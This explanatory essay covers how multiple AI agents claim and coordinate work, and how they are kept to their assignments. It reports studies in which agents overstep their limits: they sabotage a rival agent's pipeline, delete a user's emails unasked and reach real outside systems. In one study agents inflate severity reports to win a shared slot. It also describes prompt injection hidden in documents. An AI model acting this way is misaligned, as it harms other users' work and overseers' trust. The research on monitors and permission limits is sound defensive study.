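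A late write took down part of Amazon's cloud in October 2025. The programs involved were ordinary automation, not AI agents, but the failure closely resembles the timeline. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, three independent workers kept the internet addresses of a large database service up to date by applying numbered plans. Each worker checked only once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. While one worker was held up by long delays, another applied a much newer plan everywhere and began deleting old ones. The slow worker then overwrote the new plan with its old one at the service's main address, and the clean-up deleted that old plan, which left the address empty. Customers had trouble reaching the database for almost three hours. Presumably, comparing plan numbers at every write would have stopped the old plan.

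The same outage exposed a weakness of leases. They handle the crash of a single holder well, but all the holders can lose their claims together when the service behind the leases fails. Another Amazon system had to renew a lease on each of its physical servers every few minutes, and the renewals depended on the failed database, so leases expired across the fleet. When the database came back, the system had so many leases to re-establish that its attempts timed out before they could finish, and the retries added to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart machines, and it took them about three hours to restore every lease.

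### Why several machines must agree on the holder

A lock service on one machine stops when that machine fails, so engineers run copies of it, called replicas, on several machines. If agent A could get a lease from one replica and agent B could get the same lease from another, both would hold it. The replicas must therefore agree on the holder, usually by requiring a majority of them to approve each grant.

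Chubby normally has five replicas and needs three of them running. Any two groups of three among five replicas share at least one member, because 3 + 3 − 5 = 1. That shared replica has already approved A, so it will not approve B while A's lease lasts. In general, 2f + 1 replicas can tolerate f failures.

In practice, the replicas elect a leader that receives all the requests and copies each decision to the others. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduced Raft, a widely used method that divides time into numbered terms with at most one leader each. A replica answers any message from an earlier term with an error (slides of *The Raft Consensus Algorithm*, 2016), so an old leader that wakes up is rejected, as agent A was with its token of 33.

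A majority vote can't guarantee a single lock holder if a server can lose the record of its vote. Kleppmann makes this objection to Redlock, a locking method that grants a lock when a majority of five servers approve. Suppose one client gets the lock from servers 1, 2 and 3. The clock on server 3 then jumps forward, so the lock expires there early, and a second client gets it from servers 3, 4 and 5. Both clients now have majority approval for the same lock. Redlock's creator published a rebuttal, and Kleppmann stood by his conclusion. Methods such as Raft avoid the problem because wrong clocks can slow them down but can't cause them to produce two conflicting decisions.

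Requiring agreement means that some agents must stop when the network splits. If five replicas are split into groups of three and two, the group of three continues. Agents that can reach only the group of two can't take or renew a lease, even if nobody else wants it. If the network splits into groups of two, two and one, no agent can. Even without a split, replacing a failed leader takes time. Burrows reports that two recent elections took 4 and 6 seconds, and that some took as long as 30. A Chubby client that can't renew in time suspends its work until it reconnects or, after 45 seconds by default, gives up its claims.

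If each side of a split could grant its own leases, agents on both sides could keep working, but two agents could hold the same lease at once. Whether that is acceptable depends on the action. Disconnecting the order server twice has the same effect as disconnecting it once, so the security agent should probably not have to wait for a majority while an intruder is active. It is better for agents to wait before rewriting the configuration file, because two agents doing so at once can destroy each other's work.

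### Giving work to the best bidder

A lock goes to the first program that requests it, even if that program is poorly suited to the job. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) proposes that programs negotiate over tasks instead. A program with a task announces it, programs that could do it reply with bids, and the announcer awards the task to the bidder it prefers. The winner can split the task and announce the parts in the same way. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) presents this as a way for loosely connected programs to cooperate without central control.

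Roboticists have used auctions in a similar way, for example to divide places to visit among a team of robots that bid their travel distances. The order of sale matters, which a small example can show. Three agents bid the minutes they would need for three jobs, and each agent can take one job:

| Agent | Test the backups | Rebuild the server | Search the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 30 |
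| B | 11 | 30 | 25 |
| C | 15 | 28 | 16 |

Suppose the company auctions the jobs from left to right, giving each to the lowest bidder who is still free. A wins the backups with a bid of 10 minutes, C wins the rebuild with 28, and B is left with the logs at 25. The total is 63 minutes because A took a job that B could do almost as well, and was then unavailable for the job it could do far better than anyone else.

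The company can correct this by adding a time penalty to the backups, which all three agents prefer at first, and raising it one minute at a time. With a penalty of 3 minutes, the backups count as 13 minutes for A, so A prefers the rebuild at 12. They count as 18 for C, so C prefers the logs at 16. B still prefers the backups at 14. Each agent now prefers a different job, and the total without the penalty is 12 + 11 + 16 = 39 minutes.

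No other one-to-one allocation takes less total time. With the charge included, the three agents' lowest possible times are 12, 14 and 16 minutes, which add up to 42. Every one-to-one allocation includes the 3-minute charge exactly once, so the jobs themselves take at least 39 minutes in total. If agents could take two jobs, A could do both the backups and the rebuild, which would reduce the total to 38 minutes. But A would then need 22 minutes while B did nothing, whereas with one job each, everything is done in 16.

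The result depends on how accurate the bids are. An agent that can't tell the time will not reliably predict how many minutes a job will take, so a company would do better to estimate that time from records of similar jobs. The winning agent may also crash, so the company should award the job as a lease, which lets it offer the job again.

### Sixteen agents build a compiler

Carlini's project of February 2026 used a much simpler system of claims. He asked 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler from scratch in the language Rust. A compiler turns source code into a program that a machine can run, and this one had to handle the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each agent worked in its own isolated container on its own copy of the code. No agent was in charge, and Carlini provided no channel for messages. The agents shared their work through git, a system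 that records versions of files and combines changes to them. They claimed tasks as follows:

1. An agent writes a text file in a shared folder called current_tasks. A file named parse_if_statement.txt, for example, claims the work on reading "if" statements.
2. If two agents claim the same task, git accepts one claim and the other agent has to pick something else.
3. The agent does the work, fetches the changes that others have made and merges them with its own.
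4. It sends the result to the shared repository and deletes its claim.
5. A new session starts in a fresh container and looks for the next task.

These claims were locks rather than leases, since Carlini mentions no expiry time. One agent accidentally killed the loop that kept it running, and any claim it held would have stayed until someone deleted the file. Git offers some protection against late writes because it rejects changes that do not build on the latest version. But the agent can then merge the newer work and try again, so the protection depends on how well it merges. Merge conflicts were frequent, though Carlini found that Claude could resolve them.

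The claims worked while there were many separate things to fix. Each agent could take a different failing test, and once the compiler passed 99 percent of the tests, each could try to compile a different small open-source project. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is effectively one enormous test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have.

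Carlini changed the test so that the agents could make progress again. GCC, an established compiler, compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler compiled the rest. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in Claude's share. If it failed, the agent could narrow down the fault by having GCC compile more of those files. The agents then found different bugs in different files. Later, they also had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

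The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. It produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines that can build Linux 6.9 for three kinds of processor, although it uses GCC for one early step on x86 machines. The programs it compiles run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all of GCC's optimisation switched off. Towards the end, new features frequently broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests that stopped agents from submitting such changes. The project shows that simple claims on tasks can support a large piece of work, but Carlini did not test one agent working alone on the same task for comparison. The solution to the kernel problem also relied on an existing, finished compiler, and most projects have no equivalent.

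### Agents that forget to let go

Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had much more trouble with locks. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes a system in which equal agents used a shared file to see what the others were doing and claim tasks. An agent had to lock the file before updating it. Some agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Others tried to take a lock they already held, or changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Lin's later *Towards self-driving codebases* puts the figure at one to three and adds that more prompting did not help.

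If waiting for the lock was the only thing that slowed the agents down, an output equal to that of two or three agents means that each held the lock for roughly a third to a half of its working time. If an agent needs T minutes for each task and holds the lock for h of them, the team can finish at most one task every h minutes, which is the output of T/h agents.

Carlini's 16 agents did not have this problem, probably because each locked a separate task, while all of Cursor's agents needed the same file. Git also determined which agent held a claim, whereas Cursor's agents had to use the lock correctly themselves. The two teams used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

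Cursor next tried optimistic concurrency control, in which any agent may read freely but a write fails if the data has changed since that agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust. But the agents still had no leader. They avoided difficult tasks in favour of small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the project as a whole.

Cursor then separated planning from execution. In the final design, a main planner owns the whole goal and writes no code. It creates specific tasks and can hand part of the project to a sub-planner, which fully owns that part. A worker picks up one task, completes it in its own copy of the code and sends a report to the planner that created the task. Workers do not talk to each other. Cursor also tried an integrator that checked and merged everyone's work, but dropped it because hundreds of workers were waiting for that one integrator.

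This system built a web browser over a week, peaking at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour. Lin accepted that agents would sometimes edit the same file and that the code would always contain a few errors. When Cursor required every commit to be perfect, one small mistake could delay every agent, and many left their own tasks and got in each other's way trying to fix it. Carlini's agents had done much the same with the kernel. Lin instead recommends a final clean-up before release. That may be reasonable for an experimental browser, but a mistake on a live order server can reach customers before anyone fixes it.

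### How much one agent should claim

An agent could claim a whole project, a module, a file or a few lines. Larger units mean fewer leases to track but more contention, a trade-off Gray and Cheriton noticed for file leases.

If the units are too large, agents wait for things that nobody is using. Nikolaev (2026), in *Claim Plane*, tries to avoid this by letting an agent declare both what it will certainly change and what it might change. Only the certain part is reserved at the start. When the agent first tries to change something on the "might" list, the system compares the request with everyone's current claims and either grants or refuses it. Leases and fencing tokens protect the claims. Nikolaev tried the system on six pairs of coding tasks:

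| Arrangement | Pairs that had to run one after the other | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| No claims | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Everything reserved at the start | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Claims widened when needed | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Always one after the other | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Broad claims were safest here, but only because they prevented all parallel work. Nikolaev warns that the sample is too small for comparisons. The table supports his warning, since two arrangements that both ran every pair in sequence still differed by two passes.

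If the units are too small, agents finish their parts but the parts do not fit together. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, found in a simulation that n agents rewriting one file produced n − 1 merge conflicts. Across nine simulated scenarios, a monitor that warned agents about overlapping edits reduced conflicts only from 13 to 12, because most warnings came too late. A planner that gave the agents separate files and fixed the merge order before they started reduced conflicts to zero.

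Keeping agents in separate files does not always prevent errors. In Muku's test with live agents, one agent changed an invoice field from dollars to cents while another wrote code that added up invoices. The changes merged without a conflict, but the totals were wrong. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 got this right in 15 of 15 runs with a plan, compared with none of 15 when they had only a vague warning or no coordination. The plan also specified for the second agent exactly how the field would change, so the division of work can't explain all of the improvement.

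*Parallel subagents*, from a course at UT Austin, gives a stricter test. Two tasks are independent only if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes. The invoice tasks fail this test because one agent changes a definition that the other relies on.

Some dependencies do not show up in any list of files. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of one agent that speeds up a price lookup by keeping copies of recent prices, while another adds a way to update many prices at once. Each change works alone, but together they can return an old price because the bulk update does not clear the copies. On tasks built to contain dependencies like this, 105 of 108 runs failed after a clean merge. Only one of 834 runs did so on pairs of real changes that human reviewers had already accepted. Review had probably removed most such problems from the real changes,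 so how often agents cause them in everyday work is still unknown.

When two requests need the same lines of code, it may be best to give both to one agent. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of requests that clash if two agents implement them separately but that a single careful solution can satisfy, in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. One agent with both requests succeeded in 62 percent of cases. Two agents working at the same time without knowing about each other succeeded in 16 percent, and letting them exchange messages closed only a small part of the gap. Agents that took turns, as a lock would require, succeeded in around half of the cases. Taking turns stops the agents from overwriting each other by accident, but the second agent still doesn't know what the first was asked to do.

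*CodeCRDT* (2025) replaces locks with a shared document that automatically merges every edit as agents make it. Agents watch the document to avoid repeating work. This eliminated character-level merge conflicts, but edits could still conflict in meaning.

Sometimes it is best to assign a whole task to one agent. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared agents building complete programs alone and with helpers. On randomly chosen tasks, helpers raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, a single agent did as well or better. Helpers were more useful on hard tasks, but partly because they did more checking. On one such task, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47 percent of the tests alone and 77 percent with helpers, but a single agent told to study the original program's behaviour first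 passed 75 percent. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, a single agent passed 88 percent and helpers added only 2 percentage points.

Where dividing the work does help, a good unit is the smallest piece that an agent can finish and test without relying on another agent's unfinished work. The structure of the project determines how many such pieces exist. In a later run, Cursor's agents split the browser's code into many self-contained packages, and output rose severalfold, largely because agents spent less time waiting for the code to compile.

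For the order server, a lease on the server itself fits better than a claim on each action or on the company's whole network, because every action that could undo another then needs the same token. With a separate claim on each action, the security and reliability agents could still undo each other's work. A claim on the whole network would make the cost agent wait before switching off an unrelated idle machine.

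## Keeping agents to their assignments when permissions are broader

A lease on the order server keeps two agents from changing it at the same time, but it does not determine which agents should request the lease. Any agent whose permissions cover the server can take the lease, even if its assignment is unrelated.

### Why permissions stay broad

Kanchi argues that permissions remain broader than assignments because no organisation reissues its access rules for each ticket. In one of her examples, an automated account can cancel any job in a software project, though a given ticket concerns one release. People use process and review to keep the work within the assignment.

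Agents' permissions can be much broader than their tasks require. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts used 1 percent of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They also describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a common type of access token, which gives it about 40 tools in every repository its user can reach. Sixteen of those tools can make changes, but the assistant needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. A narrower token would be enough for that task, but the next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might concern another repository.

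A company could instead give each agent very few permissions at first and have a person approve each additional one, but people tend to approve almost everything. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users accepted 93 percent of its coding agent's permission prompts.

Kanchi defines a violation as a state-changing action that the system permits but the agent's assignment does not include. She calls a violation a crossing when it changes something that belongs to another agent. Reading another agent's files does not count, and neither does a failed attempt. A simple program can find crossings in a log without inferring the agent's intent, because it needs only three facts: whether the system allowed the action, who owned the resource at the time, and whether the resource changed.

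Agents have also gone beyond their assignments outside simulations. Kanchi cites Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure that Claude models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, although they had been told these were out of reach. The models compromised three outside organisations, wrongly believing that everything they could access was part of the test.

### Two simulated workplaces

Kanchi placed pairs of agents, both running the same model, in two simulated workplaces. One is the security queue described earlier, where two agents need the same escalation slot. The other is a software release platform, where each agent owns a pipeline, a series of automated jobs that must succeed by round 12. Both pipelines share a pool of machines. The agents' role lets them cancel or restart any pipeline, but written instructions assign each agent only its own. An agent that plays perfectly can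 finish by round 9 or 10 without touching the other's work.

The temptation comes from the reward. If agent i scores S_i and the other agent scores S_j, agent i receives

R_i = (1 − λ)S_i + λ(50 + (S_i − S_j)/2)

An agent's reward depends only on its own score when λ is 0, and only on the difference between the two agents' scores when λ is 1. Suppose λ is 1 and an agent is about to score 0 while the other is about to score 100. Its reward will be 50 − 50 = 0. If it sabotages the other agent by cancelling its job, so that both score 0, its reward rises to 50.

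Her main experiment used the release platform and varied three factors. The reward depended either on the agent's own result or on the difference. The menu of possible actions either included actions on the other agent's pipeline or left them out. And the instructions either stated the consequence of such an action or omitted it. The tools and permissions stayed the same, so an agent could still act on the other pipeline when the menu did not mention it. Kanchi ran 52 episodes of each of the eight combinations with three of the eight models in her study. The table gives the number of episodes with a crossing:

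| Reward depends on | Action on the menu | Consequence stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No | Either | 0 in all four cells | 0 in all four cells | 0 in all four cells |
| Own result | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Difference | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Difference | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

No agent crossed unless the menu listed the action. Under the competitive reward, stating the consequence increased crossings significantly for all three models, and Sonnet 4.5 crossed every time. By itself, making the reward competitive had a significant effect only on Sonnet 4.5. In 88 percent of the crossings on this platform, the agent's written reasoning included the reward formula or its standing relative to the other agent, which fits this pattern.

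Kanchi concludes that whether agents act outside their assignments depends on how the system presents an action, not on whether they have permission to take it. The experiment supports the claim about presentation. But agents had the same permissions in every condition, so the experiment can't show that permissions matter less.

The zeros also need qualification, because GLM-5 returned empty replies to roughly 30 percent of calls in two of the cells where the menu omitted the action. In a smaller test in the security queue, with six models and ten episodes per condition, GLM-5 crossed once when the menu omitted the action, although the paper's text says that no model did. The test otherwise showed a similar pattern. DeepSeek, for example, never crossed when the menu only listed the action, but crossed in all ten episodes when the menu also stated the effect.

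A more serious weakness is that the agent that started behind did not complete its own release in any of the 1,247 episodes. It could have succeeded with perfect play, but these agents may never have had a realistic chance. The experiment therefore shows what losing agents do to a rival, but not whether an agent would give up a legitimate plan that was working.

If menus matter this much, whoever writes them can sabotage a system without changing any permission. Kanchi points out that adding resources to a menu looks like a harmless improvement, and that the log would show the agent as the cause of the damage. A careless developer could cause the same damage by accident. Keeping other agents' resources off the menu is an easy precaution, but agents that share a system often need to know what the others are doing.

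### Models that declined

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 crossed in none of 100 episodes, 50 for each model. (The paper's abstract words this as "refuse the identical attack in 0 of 100 episodes", which sounds like the opposite.) At least 20 of those episodes did not list the action as an option, so they gave the models little temptation to cross. The fairest comparison is the version of the security queue that listed the action with its effect, where the two newer models each crossed in 0 of 10 episodes and Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each crossed in 9 of 10. Zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26 percent. Kanchi warns that Opus 5.5 may have behaved well because it recognised a test.

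When these models explained why they declined, about 88 percent of the explanations mentioned harm or fairness and only about 28 percent mentioned ownership or assignment. The reason matters because an agent that only avoids harm may still do another agent's work whenever it expects no harm, much as the engineer who restarted the payments service presumably thought she was helping.

Evidence from single agents suggests that avoiding harm is a weak substitute for respecting an assignment. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four models 286 tasks in which the agent was technically able to exceed its instructions. In one example, a user asks which emails she could delete, and the agent deletes some. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. In matched pairs of tasks, they did so in 17.9 percent of runs when this caused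 direct harm and in 20.8 percent when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Greater reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. Ordinary pressures led to more overstepping than planted malicious instructions did, so much of the overstepping would continue even if attacks were filtered out.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for agents that did not. The study did not randomly assign agents to consult the user, so differences in the kinds of task that prompt a question may explain part of the gap.

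Training can help too. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to use no more authority than its task required, and errors of excess authority fell from 4.56 to 0.79 percent. They regard this training as a supplement to permission checks that cannot replace them.

Sometimes an agent can't know whether an action is authorised. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 135 pairs of scenarios in which the same request is legitimate in one scenario and illegitimate in the other because of a single detail, such as who sent it. Without information about authorisation, ten leading models handled both scenarios correctly in 5.8 percent of pairs and carried out both requests in 55 percent. Siu and colleagues conclude that the software around the model should check authorisation.

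### Enforcing the assignment from outside

A reference monitor is a program outside the agent that checks every action against a rule and refuses those that break it. Kanchi's monitor looks up the resource named in each action and refuses the action if that resource belongs to another agent. She compared it with a judge, a smaller AI model that reads the proposed action and the map of assignments before allowing or blocking the action. The test took place in the version of the security queue where both agents could finish with time to spare, with 40 episodes per cell:

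| Model | No defence | Monitor | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 3 with crossings, 0 with missed deadlines | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 and 15 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 and 14 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

By blocking crossings, the monitor removed the harm without making either agent fail. Both agents finished on time in all 40 episodes for every model with the monitor, but without it they did so in only 16 episodes with Sonnet 4.5 and 21 with DeepSeek. The zero crossings recorded with the monitor are weak evidence, since it blocks exactly what the detector counts.

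The judge did nearly as well, but it needed 10 to 30 extra model calls per episode, while the monitor needs no model calls. At a median of 0.82 seconds each, the judge's calls add roughly 8 to 25 seconds. In a separate demonstration, the judge also blocked an action that would have helped the other agent, because the action named that agent's incident. A judge might still be worth using where assignments are ambiguous, but Kanchi did not test that.

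*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) isolates the effect of enforcement more cleanly. Five small models read documents, some with malicious instructions hidden in them, and then requested an action. Hagverdiyev submitted identical copies of each request under four arrangements. One used a broad credential, and the other three limited the agent to its task in different ways. The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. The broad credential let 1,649 of them run, while the three limited arrangements let none run and blocked no legitimate requests. Because the requests were identical, the limits could affect only what happened after a model had been misled. Hagverdiyev wrote the limits by hand, so the study doesn't show whether a company could produce accurate ones for thousands of tasks.

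Kanchi's monitor had a similar advantage, because every incident on her map had one undisputed owner who never changed. Her simulations also involved only two agents. With three or more, two could combine against another, or a series of permitted actions could cause harm. None of the agents tried to deceive the judge, and she tested only one judge model with one prompt. The results show that enforcement can work when the map is right, but they provide little evidence about maps that are incomplete or out of date.

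### Harm that stays inside the assignment

In the security queue, the most severe incident gets the slot, even if another incident already holds it. Each agent sets the severity of its own incident, so it can take the slot by overstating that severity. The monitor and the judge both allow this because the agent changes only its own resource.

Kanchi recorded three such misreports under the monitor and two under the judge. One of them made the other agent miss its deadline, the only miss in the table. The damage was small partly because the queue had time to spare. Overstating severity would presumably do more harm in a busier queue, where every delay causes a missed deadline.

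To catch a misreport, a monitor would need to learn the incident's real severity from a source other than the agent that benefits. The order server seems to have a similar weak point. The cost agent is allowed to power off idle machines. If it also records which machines are idle, it can gain authority over any machine by labeling it idle. A separate program that measures traffic should set the label instead.

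Two actions that are each acceptable can also cause harm together. For instance, one agent might copy customer records into a shared folder, and another might send its contents to a supplier. Pandey and Jain (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested nine AI judges on cases where separately permitted sequences of actions together broke a wider policy. The judges approved almost all of them when examining one action at a time, but detected the problem when shown both sequences together. To catch such cases, a monitor must compare different agents' actions or accept false alarms.

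A company that reports no crossings has shown that its agents stay within their assignments, but it still needs separate checks on what they do within them.

### Copying power and dividing it

A company can also leave permissions broad and require a second participant for dangerous actions. This works only if those actions can't happen without the second participant. Chen and colleagues distinguish two ways to add an agent to a system. In replication, the new agent can act alone, as the first agent already could, whereas separation requires the two to act together.

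They score each participant's power by averaging over their list of 599 outcomes. A participant gets 1 for an outcome it can cause alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it can't contribute. In the Codex mode that asks a user for approval, the main agent can cause 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, which gives it a score of (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764. Starting helpers doesn't change this score, but adding a required reviewer lowers it.

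The names of modes and helpers were poor guides to what they could do. OpenCode, another coding agent, has a Plan mode that blocks the usual tool for editing files. But the agent can still use the command line, so it can cause the same 537 outcomes as in the ordinary Build mode, all without anyone's approval. A helper called Explore, meant for looking through code, can also cause all 537.

In Google's Gemini CLI, review can divide power without reducing what the system can do. Three of its modes each allow 552 outcomes but require the user's confirmation for 473, 382 and 7 of them respectively. Turning on an AI reviewer adds another required participant for nearly every outcome without removing any outcomes. Only Plan mode greatly reduces the total, to 76, because it removes access to the command line.

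These comparisons suggest that a control has to cover every route to an outcome. Kanchi's monitor checked every action in a small simulation. On a real server, a monitor that checked the configuration tool but not the command line would leave the agent about as powerful as before.

The scores give every possible outcome equal weight and don't measure how often each one occurs. They also count a reviewer as a full participant regardless of how carefully it reviews, so a user who accepts 93 percent of prompts counts as much as one who reads them all.

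### Passing authority down a chain

When an agent starts a helper, and the helper starts another, each handover can spread permissions further than anyone intended. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent pass on only the permissions the sub-task needs, so that an attacker who takes over the last agent in the chain gains very little. They suggest access tokens that carry restrictions, such as read-only access to one project folder. Each agent in the chain can add restrictions before handing the token on. They note that MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools, had no built-in way to restrict permissions like this and gave a caller either full use of a tool or none.

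*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into an exact rule. Each grant lists a purpose, the kinds of data the agent may carry, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to, and the number of further handovers allowed. A new grant's purpose must fall within the old one, its data, operations and destinations must be subsets of the old sets, and it must allow fewer further handovers. If H_0 is the set of actions that the user's original grant allows and H_k is the set after k handovers, then H_k ⊆ H_(k−1) ⊆ … ⊆ H_0, so no agent in the chain can do anything that the original grant did not allow.

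Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent hands the formatting to a helper. The first agent may read, rewrite, send and delegate, while the helper may only rewrite the text and send it to the user. A clause hidden in the contract instructs whoever reads it to send the text to an outside address. Even if the helper obeys, the monitor blocks the message because the helper isn't permitted to send to that address. The helper can't get round this by starting another helper with wider access. If the user cancels the task, that also revokes every permission passed down the chain, so a helper that resumes late can't continue.

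Tran-Truong and colleagues found that two models followed planted instructions in 42 and 44 of 45 runs, but the monitor blocked every resulting action. The rule can't fix an initial grant that was too broad. It also can't stop an agent from leaking secrets through a destination the task needs, if outsiders can observe that destination, so a company needs to check what agents send there.

Some chains don't fit the subset rule. In an example from an O'Reilly article, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to transfer the money. Only the banking agent needs the power to move money, so the last agent in the chain has a power that the middle one lacks. The bookkeeping agent passes on only a request, and the banking agent has to check that the request came from an authorised payer.

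The article's examples are plausible, though its author has an interest in the problem because he is developing a protocol for such checks. In another example, an assistant with access to customer transactions asks a second agent to summarise them. The second agent now has records that no rule allowed it to see. A monitor that checks only the assistant's access to the database would miss this. To catch it, the monitor would also have to check what the assistant sends to other agents, as DelegateGuard does.

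Long delegation chains also make it harder to trace a decision back to a person. Tomašev and colleagues would make each agent answer to the one that delegated to it, even for work it passes on to other agents. At certain points, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. Stopping looks more practical, since agents have no assets to pay for damage. Accountability is even more complicated when chains cross between companies.

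### Can least privilege close the gap?

The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. *SkillScope* (2026) takes this definition from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper on computer security and notes that the same action can be proper in one task and excessive in another. If permissions matched assignments perfectly, no agent could act outside its assignment.

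Amazon made a version of this argument about an outage in December 2025, when a service that shows customers their cloud costs went down after an engineer used Kiro, the company's AI coding agent. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". A narrower role might well have prevented the outage, but the safeguard The Stack reports is mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which adds a second participant and may leave the role as broad as before.

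Kanchi replies that nobody can keep permissions current for every task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, accepts that this is true for people, because each change takes somebody's time. But an agent receives its task as text, so a program can work out the permissions when the task arrives.

Noyan trained a small model on 500 tasks from an invented company and tested it on another 100. The study measured exposure by the permissions agents held, giving riskier ones more weight. Compared with giving every agent all fifteen permissions, limiting agents by department reduced exposure by 27.9 percent, and adding the model brought the reduction to 84.4 percent. But 23 percent of tasks then lacked a permission they needed, above the 10 percent limit Noyan had set beforehand for real use.

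The task model would not have prevented Kanchi's crossings either. Each of its fifteen permissions covers a kind of tool, such as reading databases or sending external email, so two agents working on the same queue would both receive permission to edit incidents, including each other's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that least privilege must also apply to the particular object, recipient or amount in each action, which is the level at which a crossing happens.

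Parkinson and colleagues propose a compromise that does not require correctly predicting at the start which permissions an agent will need. An agent would begin with few permissions and borrow more under a lease, within limits set by the owner. Each added permission would use up part of a budget, and the agent would know how much while planning. In their example, permission to read has a weight of 1, to write 3, and to administer 9. The deduction also grows as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of properties, such as exposure to untrusted content, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change things. It is multiplied by 1.5 for an agent with one of these three properties and by 3 for an agent with two, and the agent cannot acquire the third, however large its budget. Nobody has yet tested whether agents would respond sensibly to these deductions. Agents' tool choices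 do have some room for improvement, since in one study that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents chose a needlessly powerful tool more than 30 percent of the time.

Kanchi's own defence weakens her objection, because her monitor needs a current map of who owns each incident. The monitor will enforce outdated assignments unless the company keeps this map current, and a company that can do that could also derive permissions from it. The disagreement therefore depends on whether assignments exist in a current record that a program can read. Ticket systems and on-call rotas may already provide one. Where they do, the simplest arrangement is probably to leave the roles broad and have the monitor check each action against the record, so that nobody has to reissue credentials when a ticket is reassigned.

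If people assign work in conversation and never write it down, neither narrow permissions nor a monitor will match the assignments. Omissions from the record also do more harm under a strict monitor. For example, if no agent's assignment includes the order server's backups, the monitor will block any agent that tries to repair them.

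## Gaps: tasks that nobody covers

The company's backups went untested because no rule mentioned them. In this simplest kind of gap, O(a), the set of agents with authority to take action a, is empty. Anyone can find the gap by comparing the list of duties with the list of things the company runs. Other gaps are harder to find because the list of duties looks complete. The owner of a task may lack the means to do it. Two forces may each expect the other to do it, with nobody above both to decide. Or several people in one team may share the task and each believe that a colleague is doing it. American military history has a well-documented case of each of these three.

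### An owner without the means

In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Republican Guard was escaping from Kuwait. Several of its divisions had moved into position to protect Highway 8 and a causeway that led out. *The Great Escape*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that coalition leaders knew some Iraqi troops were shielding the movement of others.

The fire support coordination line lay far ahead of the coalition's ground troops at the time, and aircraft need the land commander's approval to attack targets short of it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Joint Fire Drill* (1998), an editorial that takes the Air Force's side, blames the line for the escape. Army artillery could not reach the retreating troops, and the Air Force lacked the authority to attack them.

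The strip of ground short of the line had an owner, the land commander, but an owner also needs the means to act. Somebody can take action a only if at least one agent belongs to both O(a) and C(a), the set of agents able to take that action. According to the editorial, the Army had authority over the strip but its guns lacked the range, and the aircraft that could reach it had no authority to act there.

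The land commander could still have approved air strikes in the strip. Another writer, in the opening pages of Hall's paper on joint operations, gives the airman's view that such a deep line kept the air commander from concentrating his forces against the Guard. Approving strikes one at a time was presumably too slow for a massed attack on troops who were already leaving.

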